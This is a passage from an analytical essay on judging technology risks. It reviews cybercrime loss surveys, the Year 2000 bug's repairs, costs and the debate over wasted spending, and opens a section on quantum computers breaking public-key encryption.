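Officials often support these warnings with estimates of what cybercrime already costs, many of which come from surveys. Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) how a single respondent's answer can account for most of a national estimate.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. Ten report losses, nine of $200 and one of $50,000. Those losses total $51,800, which scales up to a national estimate of $10.4 billion, and $10 billion of that comes from the one large report. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $1.4 billion, and the typical victim lost $200 in either case.

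Exaggerated answers in loss surveys don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to balance them. In a 2006 survey on identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, staff threw out two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. Florêncio and Herley found similar lopsidedness elsewhere, including in a 2007 survey of phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords), where the average loss was $857 and the median was $200.

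Surveys can also underestimate losses even when respondents answer honestly. If a few victims bear most of the losses, most samples will miss them, and the occasional sample that includes them will produce a huge estimate. Similarly, an average of annual losses before NotPetya would have included nothing like it, so past losses are poor evidence for or against a rare catastrophe.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Ross Anderson of Cambridge University and colleagues, took a more careful approach. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after many people doubted a government-backed estimate of £27 billion a year. Anderson's group examined each type of crime separately, distinguishing what criminals earned, what victims lost, indirect costs such as lost trust, and spending on defence. They declined to add these up because they feared people would quote the total out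 of context. For newer crimes such as spam, the indirect and defence costs were often at least ten times what the criminals earned. The group advised spending less on anticipating computer crime and more on catching the people responsible.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated an earlier study of what cybercrime costs. By then about half of all property crime had moved online, but the pattern of costs had changed surprisingly little, and the paper still recommended spending more on police. That makes sense for fraud, where a few gangs do much of the harm, but it does little against a foreign army's hackers, whom police cannot arrest. The two studies therefore cannot settle how much to spend on preventing a catastrophic attack.

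### False alarm, early warning or undecided

The forecast contains two claims, and they have fared differently. The milder one was an early warning that hostile states would break into infrastructure and use computers for expensive sabotage, and events between 2015 and 2017 bore it out. It was also partly neglected, since utilities and companies had done too little by then. Maersk, for example, could rebuild its network quickly only because one copy of a vital database survived in an office in Ghana that had lost power before the attack.

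The extreme claim, that several countries could already paralyse the United States and kill thousands in fifteen minutes, looks wrong as a description of 2010. Russia has had strong reasons to do this to Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022, but it has cut off far more electricity with missiles and drones than with software. The claim remains unsettled as a forecast. Calling it a false alarm would require knowing that the harm would not have come even if nobody had prepared for it.

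The years without a national catastrophe are some evidence of how likely one is. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding one for the 35 years since Schwartau's testimony would be under 3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 70 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that a catastrophe was imminent, but almost no evidence against the view that it was unlikely and still worth preparing for. The past is also a weak guide to future risk, because attackers improve and AI that finds and exploits flaws lowers the skill they need.

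On the evidence available in 2012, half a per cent of the defence budget was a reasonable amount to spend on the threat, and the basic standards that the Senate rejected were probably worth having. The best investments were those that would be useful even if no attack came. A utility that can run its substations by hand, as Ukraine's engineers did, will also recover faster from a storm or a bad software update.

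To settle the remaining disagreement, forecasters would have to make specific predictions. They could, for example, give a probability that by the end of 2036 a cyberattack will cut power to ten million people for three days, or cost $100 billion. They should give separate probabilities for peacetime and for a war between major powers, since a peaceful decade would reveal little about what Volt Typhoon could do with its access in a war. Governments could narrow the range of estimates sooner by testing how long real utilities take to restore supplies without their computers and publishing the results.

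## The Year 2000 problem: how the danger was estimated and given priority

In the Year 2000 problem, some calculations with two-digit years were bound to go wrong when 99 gave way to 00. Nobody disputed the date, but people disagreed about how many calculations would fail and how much the failures would matter.

A borrower who takes out a $1,000 loan at 5 per cent simple interest from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 owes seven years' interest, or $350. A program that keeps only two digits of each year subtracts 98 from 05 and gets minus 93 years. It then credits the borrower with $4,650 or, if it ignores minus signs, charges that amount. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem used the same dates to explain the fault and warned that some wrong answers might go unnoticed until much later.

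Storing years as two digits made sense in the early 1960s, when a byte of main memory cost about $1 and a punched card held only 80 characters. Programmers also assumed that their software would be replaced long before 2000.

### Two ways to repair a date

The most thorough repair was to widen the date field, so that 980701 became 19980701. This was permanent, but every program that read the record also had to be changed, or it would read the next item from the wrong place. The New York Review of Books described how the change affected other programs and databases.

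The cheaper repair left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes PCs that read 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079, and 80 to 99 as 1980 to 1999. With this rule, the bank's program subtracts 1998 from 2005 and correctly gets seven. But the rule fails again in 2080, and it treats a customer born in 1935 as born in 2035, so it suited loans better than pensions.

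Changing one date was easy, but finding all the dates could take years. In *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for the US Congress, Nunno (1999) noted that programmers might have to read millions of lines of code, some in languages few of them still knew. Some companies had lost the source code for their programs. After the repairs, companies had to test each system with all the others that exchanged data with it. For a large bank, the problem therefore resembled the five-year repair in the invented example at the start, except that the failure was certain.

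### From a classroom example to a national priority

Ross Anderson writes in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that computer science students at Cambridge had been hearing about the problem since the mid-1970s. He met it in practice in 1986 at a British bank that was installing new accounting software. The bank's computer security manager pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, first with 180-day deposits and then with shorter ones. The bank could therefore use the new system for at most four years before it had to start replacing it. Senior managers answered that the board had approved the plan. The security manager resigned in February 1987, and the bank eventually spent heavily on repairs.

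This is one former employee's account, but it describes an unusually clear case of a neglected warning, made when the bank could still have chosen different software. The New York Stock Exchange, by contrast, started early and had finished its repairs by 1996, after seven years' work costing $30 million. BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* reports that Computerworld magazine tried to alert a wider audience in 1993 with an article that compared the problem to a car crash. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70 per cent of IT managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and only 8 per cent of the organisations had done a full audit.

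Congress held its first hearing on the problem on 16 April 1996. Estimates given there put the cost of repairs at $30 billion for the federal government's systems and up to $600 billion worldwide (Nunno, *Year 2000 Problem*, 1999). That July, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked President Clinton to set up a special commission, but Clinton did not. In February 1998, after more pressure from the Senate, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, and told agency heads to give the problem their highest priority. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the share of critical federal systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999.

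Britain set up Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to warn private companies. The Labour government elected in 1997 added a second body, Action 2000, and raised that body's budget from £1 million to £17 million. The government also set aside £70 million to improve computer skills in small and medium-sized firms. Anderson thought the campaign was fragmented. Responsibility passed from one minister to another, and the Medical Devices Agency refused to collect information on which equipment was safe, so hundreds of hospitals had to write separately to the same manufacturers. Australia's federal government ran its own programme and passed a law in 1999 to protect companies that shared information about their readiness.

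### How a fixed date put pressure on companies

Because every organisation faced the same deadline, outsiders could ask each one whether its systems would work in 2000. By 1997 most British audit firms had told their clients that they needed proof that critical systems would work. Without it, the auditors might not be able to approve accounts that assumed the company would stay in business. Companies then asked their suppliers for proof. Harihareswara (2019), in *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, briefly reviewed research on why institutions acted and concluded that media alarm helped, but that regulators, auditors, insurers and industry groups were also crucial.

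Concern about share prices discouraged companies from disclosing their Year 2000 risks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, told public companies that existing rules covered these risks, but the disclosures of March 1998 were disappointing. Senate staff heard privately that many corporations would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. In October 1998 Congress gave companies some legal protection for statements made in good faith.

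Much of the proof was worth little. Anderson found that suppliers' letters seemed written by lawyers to promise nothing. According to Thomas, who had run the consultancy Deloitte's Year 2000 services, some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy replacements. The pressure was weakest on small firms. In one survey the Senate committee cited, more than 40 per cent of 14 million small American businesses planned to do nothing.

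### Why the repair bills kept rising

The Senate committee reprinted estimates that Business Week collected from ten large companies in December 1998. The total of these estimates had risen from about $2 billion to $3.5 billion, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Company | Earlier estimate | Estimate in late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $300 million | $900 million |
| General Motors | $400–500 million | $890 million |
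| Merrill Lynch | $375 million | $560 million |
| Chase Manhattan | $300 million | $363 million |
| Sears | $63 million | $143 million |
| McDonald's | $8 million | $30 million |

Federal cost estimates rose even faster, from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). The first official figure was therefore much too low, but the $30 billion that Congress heard in 1996 was too high, at more than three times the 1999 estimate.

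Rising bills strengthened the case for starting early, because they were good evidence that repairs took longer than expected. But an expensive repair can prevent a failure that would only have been a nuisance, so the bills were poor evidence of how much damage the fault would do. Some of the money went on things that organisations wanted anyway. Agencies planned to spend part of their emergency funds on new PCs and network equipment, and one Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

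### From mainframes to chips

The warning about business software was sound because accounts, payrolls and pensions depend on dates, programmers could see the fault in the code, and failures had already begun. The consultancy Cap Gemini found that 7 per cent of 128 large American companies had experienced Year 2000 problems by December 1997, and 37 per cent by March 1998.

Campaigners extended the warning to embedded chips, the small processors built into lifts, pumps, medical devices and factory machines. There were billions of these chips, so great damage seemed possible even if only a tiny fraction failed. Nunno was still making this argument in April 1999. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the fraction, and most people who quoted one had not measured it. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* stated that the United States had 35 billion chips and that 1 to 5 per cent would fail,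 which implies between 350 million and 1.75 billion failures.

Industrial controllers could mishandle dates. On 31 December 1996 an aluminium smelter shut down, damaging its equipment, because its software subtracted the day of the year from 366 and could not handle a result of zero. Engineers warned a sister plant in Tasmania in time for it to switch to manual control. Although this was a leap-year fault, it showed that an error in a simple date calculation could stop a factory.

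A chip could do harm on 1 January 2000 only if it kept track of the date, got the new year wrong and used the date for something important. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those had a fault, or 0.4 per cent of all the controllers tested. A British government report found that about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed compliance tests, but a system could fail without doing any harm. A heart monitor in Cambridge would print the wrong date on its tape, which didn't matter because doctors interpreted the tape straight away and kept only their report.

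Some analysts did distinguish between kinds of chip. Before the date change, Tech Monitor reported these forecasts by Andy Kyte of the research firm Gartner:

| Type of device | Forecast failure rate |
|---|---|
| Simple controllers, as in washing machines and door chimes | 1 in 100,000 |
| Processors that get the date from a clock elsewhere | Less than 0.25% |
| Processors with a clock on the same circuit board | 7% briefly, 2% persistently |
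| Large control systems, as in petrochemical plants | At least 35% |

In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee said that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts had projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the forecast was 0.001 per cent. Gartner estimated that 50 billion embedded devices were in use worldwide, according to the NZ Herald. If these rates are applied to all of them, the expected number of failures falls from at least a billion to 500,000.

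The new rate is the same as Kyte's 1 in 100,000 for the simplest controllers, and the old one is close to Kyte's 2 per cent for processors with their own clocks. Somebody may therefore have applied a rate for a small group of chips to all of them, though the committee did not explain where either figure came from. The two sets of forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because if processors with their own clocks failed 2 per cent of the time, they could make up at most one device in 2,000 without pushing the average above 0.001 per cent. Either these processors were very rare, or Gartner's rate for them was also much too high.

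### Forecasts of a recession

Ed Yardeni, a well-known Wall Street economist, predicted a world recession, and at one point put the chance of one at 70 per cent. According to *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics*, his reasoning was that computer failures in the oil industry could cause a repeat of the energy crisis of 1973–74. Instead, the American economy grew by about 4 per cent in 2000 and the world economy by nearly 5 per cent. The next US recession began in March 2001, after a collapse in technology shares.

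Yardeni's figure was much higher than many engineers would have given. In July 1998 Anderson gave Cambridge staff an assessment that was, by Anderson's account, fairly typical of engineers working on the problem:

- 5 per cent for serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days
- 15 per cent for lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities
- 60 per cent for indirect harm from business failures abroad
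- 20 per cent for no measurable damage to the economy

Anderson meant the 5 per cent only as a rough order of magnitude. The last outcome is the closest to what happened, so Anderson gave most of the probability to the wrong outcomes, especially failures abroad. Even so, a 5 per cent chance of a national breakdown was enough to justify a large programme of repairs, so a reader who accepted Anderson's numbers and rejected Yardeni's would still have given the problem high priority.

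### What officials could have known by mid-1999

In February 1999 the Senate committee expected some disruption but had no data suggesting a national economic or social collapse. It thought a prolonged nationwide blackout was unlikely, although only about half of electricity companies had finished their repairs by December 1998. Tests on more than 80 per cent of the public telephone network had gone well. Yet the committee's chairmen told colleagues that they could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "the data simply does not exist".

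Some of the missing data existed, but many companies kept their results private for fear of lawsuits or lost business. Cambridge University's departments reported on their systems in early 1999, but Anderson's account came out only on 11 December. Anderson found no fault that would have had a serious effect if people had ignored it until January 2000, and concluded that small businesses doing nothing were probably acting rationally. That conclusion holds better for customers than for manufacturers, because scanners and other major equipment would have failed without the software corrections that their makers supplied in time.

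Events during 1999 offered another test of the damage estimates. Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) reported a May 1999 forecast that about 25 per cent of all Year 2000 failures would happen before the date itself, and only 8 per cent within two weeks of it. If total damage had been heading for $400 billion, and early failures were about as costly as later ones, roughly $100 billion of it should have appeared by the end of 1999. Instead, dates that pundits had expected to cause widespread trouble, such as 1 January and 9 September 1999, passed quietly. This was useful evidence about business software, which handles future dates, but not about chips that only read the current date. For those, people had to rely on testing.

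Officials' public statements about the Year 2000 problem became calmer, but its priority did not fall. The estimated federal cost rose by $1.2 billion between February and May 1999, and in June Clinton ordered the creation of a centre to coordinate information about failures. By late 1999 Action 2000's greatest concern was that people would panic, according to The Independent's *Network*.

The Senate committee later defended the effort by pointing to the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999. That evidence is a good defence of the decision to start, but a weaker one of continuing to press small organisations to check every device after early results showed little danger. Business systems deserved their high ranking throughout 1999, because repairs were unfinished and a large bank could not run without these systems. Governments would have done better to collect and publish test results for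 ordinary equipment. Doing so would have cost little and might have let them lower its priority months earlier.

### What agencies put off

Repairs took money and programmers from other work. Congress told the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, to spend $376.7 million of its budget for new systems on repairs, and shifted $1 billion to them within the Defense Department from other computing and national security programmes. In May 1998 the tax agency's commissioner asked Congress to postpone reforms it had ordered, warning that it would otherwise be "virtually impossible" to have the computers ready. The repairs also delayed a new payment system for Medicare patients' home care.

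Security work probably suffered too. GAO warned in April 1998 that agencies busy fixing dates might neglect protection against intruders. In June 1999 it reported that agencies had postponed many technology projects and that unmet demands, including computer security, had grown. That October, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) reported significant security weaknesses at 22 of the largest federal agencies. Reported computer security incidents rose from 1,334 in all of 1993 to 4,398 in the first half of 1999.

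GAO had already found serious weaknesses at 10 of the 15 largest agencies in 1996, before most of the repairs began, so the Year 2000 work cannot have been the main cause. Nobody measured how much the work worsened the weaknesses. The government's national plan for protecting computer systems from attack, which officials had expected to issue in late October 1999, came out on 7 January 2000.

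## Whether the Year 2000 repairs were necessary

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, published eight weeks later, listed hundreds of computer faults but no serious disruption. In the United States, a ground station for spy satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the date as 1900. English registrars' computers recorded newborns as born in 1900, and a system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its output by 45 per cent. The committee took its list partly from news reports and could not confirm that the date change had caused every fault.

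Later that January, programme managers from governments and large companies met to compare their experiences. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that about 80 per cent of the failures were insignificant, 16 per cent caused brief interruptions and 4 per cent caused significant ones. PCs failed most often and embedded systems least often. Such severity labels are imprecise, though. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) described faults at two Spanish nuclear reactors as critical, but the Senate committee's list records them as affecting only non-critical computers.

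Nobody kept a common account of the cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion. The Senate committee put the federal share at $8.5 billion. Gartner estimated the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. The committee's report gives world estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. Robin Guenier, who ran Britain's Taskforce 2000, put the world figure at nearly £400 billion, or more than $600 billion.

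The committee judged that the effort was justified. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had argued in 1999 that it was excessive, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted.

### The case that the work was justified

Some of the faults were real. In Columbia Engineering's oral history, Martyn Thomas recalls a British grocer whose computer rejected tinned meat in the late 1980s because it read the use-by date, 01/00, as January 1900. The shop reordered, and the computer rejected the new tins too. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the Ministry of Defence found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35 per cent needed fixing.

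The most useful evidence comes from people who ran unrepaired software with the clock set forward. A programmer at a grocery company described one such test in a pseudonymous comment on Quiggin's blog post *An echo of Y2K* (2009). The test systems could not issue purchase orders or invoices, or take deliveries.

The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax authority, spent £30 million on repairs. The government estimated that dealing with a failure of the authority's main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At the top of that range, the repairs were worth the money if the failure they prevented had at least a one in ten chance of happening. For old software that calculated tax from dates, the chance was probably well above that.

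Defenders of the repairs also had to explain why countries that started late did so well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, answered that late starters reused other people's work. In 1996 companies expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair each line of mainframe code, and they expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut it to a few pennies. Early starters had also found out which equipment was at risk, so late starters could go straight to it.

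John Koskinen, who led the American Year 2000 effort, thought exaggerated claims that most of the problem could not be fixed in time had misled more people than exaggerations of its size (*Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, 2000). On this view, forecasters mainly misjudged whether there was enough time for repairs.

Some of the spending had lasting benefits. One region of Britain's customs service cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 per cent without becoming less effective. Such benefits are a weak justification for the whole cost, because an organisation could have tidied up its computers without checking every date.

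The committee added that nobody would ever know the full extent of the failures, because companies and governments had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although news services had found many there. So a lack of reports does not show that there were few failures. But unreported failures support Quiggin's argument as much as the committee's, since a fault that a company can repair before its customers notice did not need an expensive search beforehand.

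Guenier compared the spending to fire insurance and thought organisations that did little were lucky, like an uninsured homeowner whose house doesn't burn down. Insurers had refused to cover Year 2000 losses except on near-impossible terms, which is good evidence that the uncertainty was real. But the comparison gets weaker as the number of houses grows, because if thousands of uninsured houses all survive, either fires were rare or something else was protecting them. Guenier accepted that companies had perhaps spent too much, but thought nobody could have known this in advance.

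### The case that most of the money was a waste

Quiggin's main evidence was what happened to those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. That November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had not prepared.

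Many organisations had an early test when their 2000 financial year began in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. Quiggin asserted in a 2009 post, without citing a survey, that none had serious problems. One version of Gartner's forecast put 35 per cent of all failures in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero such failures, even if repairs stopped.

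That estimate is too simple. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ransomware, seeing no events is compatible with an expected number of up to three. Doubling that gives up to six expected critical failures in 2000, one of which could have been at a large bank. The organisations with the most to lose had also done the most repairs by 1999, so their good results are weak evidence about unrepaired systems. Still, the lack of critical failures in 1999 was strong evidence against thousands of failures in 2000.

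Quiggin also argued that designers of embedded chips had reason not to rely on the date, because a device that loses the date whenever somebody changes its battery would break at every battery change if it relied on the date. The smelter that shut down over a leap-year fault in 1996 shows that designers did not always avoid this, but most evidently did.

### Where fix on failure works

Quiggin's alternative was to fix on failure, as organisations do with most software faults. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system.

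That exception is too narrow. The better test is whether an organisation can manage without a system for as long as the repair takes. An airliner cannot manage for a minute without navigation. Guenier pointed out that a small firm can write its invoices by hand for a week. A pension agency's computer does not need to respond from second to second, but millions of people would miss payments if repairing it took a month. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a later blog essay, had found faults in medical laboratory systems. Blood samples spoil, so a few days without those systems would have meant lost tests as well as a backlog.

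Waiting to fix systems until they fail works only if someone notices the failure and programmers are available to repair it. A cash register that stops working is obvious, but a loan program may charge slightly wrong interest for months. One company can wait until January 2000 to call a programmer, but if every bank does so, they will all need the same programmers in the same week.

Suppose a hypothetical shop has 20 electronic devices, and checking each one costs $100. One device in a hundred has a date fault that would cost $1,000 in lost trade before it was repaired. Checking every device would cost $2,000 and avoid an expected loss of $200, so the shop should wait. A bank whose ledger is almost certain to fail, and would take a year to repair, should start early at almost any price.

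### Testing the comparison between countries

Italy and Britain look like a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher give similar groups different treatment. Forecasters had expected large differences between countries. In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a prediction that half of Japan's companies would suffer a critical failure, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. Japan had many small faults but no serious disruption. Comparing countries this way is fair only if they were otherwise alike and the late starters really did little.

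The usual objection is that the countries that spent little on repairs depended less on computers. This is reasonable for poor countries, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy. The Cooperation Center's index of spending in 50 countries was already adjusted for the number of automated systems, and it still ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Fewer computers cannot explain that gap of about 160 times.

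The kind of computer may have mattered more than the number of computers. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Koskinen told a House hearing that most countries used off-the-shelf software and had few old custom-built systems. Quiggin, by contrast, thought the less advanced countries should have had more old mainframes, and so more trouble. Neither gave figures on the age of the software.

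Italy also prepared more than it seemed to. According to Umpleby, its Year 2000 coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months, and when he began checking with the main utilities, they told him the work was done. Multinational companies had been working with the utilities because their Italian operations needed power and telephones. Motorola, for example, paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year. The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* reports that air traffic was also cut to 80 per cent of normal as a precaution.

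Umpleby heard about the multinationals from people who had run Year 2000 programmes and had an interest in believing that preparation worked. But the US government had relied on the same information before the date. By November 1999 its embassies had learned from multinationals that local utilities were in good shape, and the government decided against evacuating Americans or sending large emergency stocks abroad. So Italy's utilities were not an unprepared group.

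Other parts of Italy did worse. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data, and 20 small town governments reported problems. Unless Bari had a backup, repairing the program afterwards could not have recovered the data. The other failures were nuisances, roughly as Quiggin would have predicted.

Many organisations avoided the date by setting their clocks back. A computer set to 1972 has the right weekdays for 2000 and will not reach the year 00 for another 28 years. The Senate committee thought that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind. Iraq did this on an oil export pipeline. These systems are not evidence that the fault was harmless, because someone had worked around it. They do show that a cheap workaround could last for a while, though it left the dates wrong and a proper repair still to be done.

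Shared software matters most. An article in The Conversation argues that suppliers sent corrections worldwide, so those who didn't prepare benefited from the work of those who did. Readers can check this against the Senate committee's list, which includes users who had not installed the corrections. Merchants who skipped a free update to CyberCash's payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not updated its BizWorks program. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that lacked an upgrade from their supplier.

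These cases are better evidence than the comparison between countries, because the users had the same product and probably differed mainly in whether they had installed the update. They suggest that the faults were real and that updates prevented them, but also that a typical failure was an inconvenience that a late update could fix.

Quiggin replied that if Italy could rely on American work, Australia should have done the same. This is a good argument for any single country, and the falling price of repairs strengthens it. But not every country could have relied on others, because somebody had to write the tools and updates. According to the Cooperation Center, the early starters were also the ones that depended most on computers and for which waiting was riskiest.

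Spending varied widely even among governments that took the problem seriously. By the British government's figures, Britain's central government spent about £380 million, the Dutch government £570 million and the US federal government more than £5 billion. That is roughly £6 a head in Britain, £36 in the Netherlands and £18 in the United States. None of the three had serious trouble. Britain's figure excludes its health service and local councils, which spent about £550 million more, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still wide enough to suggest that some governments could have spent less.

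### Records that would settle it

No record compares failures in prepared and unprepared organisations, though British surveys came close to providing one. They found that about 5 per cent of private firms had computer failures, and that 86 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had finished preparing or were on course to do so by October 1999. If all the failures happened in the other 14 per cent, more than a third of the unprepared firms were hit, and preparation worked very well. If failures were equally common in both groups, preparation had no effect that the survey could detect. The two surveys covered somewhat different firms, and the published totals do not show how the failures were divided between the groups.

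Companies kept old copies of their programs, so researchers could have tested in a laboratory whether larger systems needed the repairs. They could have taken a random sample, set the clocks to January 2000 and recorded what broke, how long the repair took and what the business could have done meanwhile. Many organisations ran such tests on their own systems before 2000, but most private bodies did not publish the results.

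Governments showed little interest afterwards in whether the repairs had been necessary. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on them, and Quiggin found that the official account was a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits.

### Who would have taken the blame

Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' lopsided incentives. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would save the organisation some money if all went well, and take the blame if it did not. A manager who argued for repairing everything in advance was safe either way, because of the preparedness paradox.

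| The manager argued for | If serious failures followed | If nothing serious happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing everything | The manager had done everything possible | The repairs got the credit |
| Fix on failure | Blame, and perhaps a lawsuit | A modest saving and little thanks |

A sceptic therefore bore all the risk of being wrong but shared the benefit of being right with everyone else. Quiggin thought that lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States, where juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly ignores a small risk. Terry Holzer, the manager of a Montana electricity cooperative, called the preparations "somewhat of an overkill" in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite*. He made them out of duty to customers and fear of being sued.

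This weakens a popular defence of the spending. Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee on the problem, argued that federal money was well spent because private companies had spent heavily too, and their boards would never have permitted waste. But boards faced the same incentives as officials. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), the Commerce Department expected firms in concentrated markets to copy their competitors' precautions, and regulated firms that could pass on their costs to try to find every fault. Repairs usually cost less than 1 per cent of a company's operating revenue, according to Umpleby, so managers could spend first and adjust their budgets later. Guenier defended the work by saying that no major organisation known to him had cut its project back as it learned more, but that is also what we would expect if Quiggin is right.

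Quiggin went further, arguing that only English-speaking countries had a large official response, partly because their legal systems invite such lawsuits. The spending figures don't fit this well. Sweden ranked first in the Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts told the Senate committee's staff that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States. But fear of blame can prompt spending even without the threat of lawsuits, so these figures don't refute the general argument.

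Biased incentives do not show that the repairs were wasteful, because people who have them are sometimes right. Owners of small firms are a better comparison because their incentives were balanced, since they paid for both the checks and any failures. Many in the United States had planned to do nothing. Guenier attributed such decisions to ignorance. Some probably were made in ignorance, but the decisions turned out well.

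Quiggin suggested giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against proposed saints. He doubted that this would have prevented the overspending but thought it might have reduced it.

### Mainframes, chips and small firms

Nobody has broken down the $100 billion by type of repair, so Quiggin's claim that most of it was wasted can't be proved or refuted. Each type of repair is easier to judge separately.

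Repairing the mainframe software of banks, insurers, tax offices and pension agencies was necessary, because these organisations could not have worked by hand for as long as the repair took. Quiggin has come to accept most of this, agreeing in the later essay's comments that the work was a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. Some of them paid too much by starting before the best tools existed, but those tools arrived only in 1999, and a bank that counted on them in 1996 would have risked its survival.

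The warning was a false alarm for most embedded chips. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, even when chips in power and telephone equipment had a date fault, "failure" often meant missing management information, with no loss of service. The control systems of power grids, water networks and chemical plants still deserved a thorough check. Only six to eight companies made them, so engineers could find the vulnerable models without inspecting every chip. Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute told the January conference that the industry had been fairly confident, but not sure, that the grid would work. With that much at stake, the remaining doubt justified more testing of the grid, but it didn't justify checking microwave ovens, which the advice to Quiggin's government board had recommended.

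Small firms were mostly right to wait, provided that they installed their suppliers' free updates and kept a copy of their accounts. Britain spent £58 million on the Action 2000 campaign, which also worked on essential services, and set aside another £26 million to train people in small firms. In September 1999 the campaign posted a "last chance" guide to 1.3 million businesses. A single page telling them to install the updates would probably have had most of the same benefit.

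## How cryptographers set a deadline for a threat with no known date

The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and people argued about how much damage it would do. Cryptographers have known since 1994 what a large quantum computer could break, but nobody knows when one will exist, or whether one ever will.

### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key encryption protects most private traffic on the internet. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest and most common systems, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from a 2,048-bit product (617 digits) on an ordinary computer.

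In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer by finding the length of a repeating cycle. For 15, one such cycle comes from multiplying by 7 repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has four steps. The remainder halfway through is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours of the halfway remainder usually share a factor with the number being factored, and ordinary arithmetic can find it quickly.

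For a 2,048-bit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can do the multiplications for a huge range of steps in one combined state. Interference then cancels most of the misleading results, and an ordinary computer can work out the cycle's length from the number measured.

Related versions of Shor's algorithm break the other widely used public-key systems, including those based on elliptic curves. The mathematics is not in doubt. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents the attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve in a form that a computer can check. Ordinary secret-key ciphers are much safer against quantum attacks. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, searches 2ⁿ keys in about 2^(n/2) steps, so doubling the key length restores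 the lost security.

### From a future machine to a present problem

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first use public-key methods to agree on a secret key, a step called key exchange. They then encrypt everything else with that key. A spy who records the conversation today could use Shor's algorithm years later to recover the key and read it all. This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

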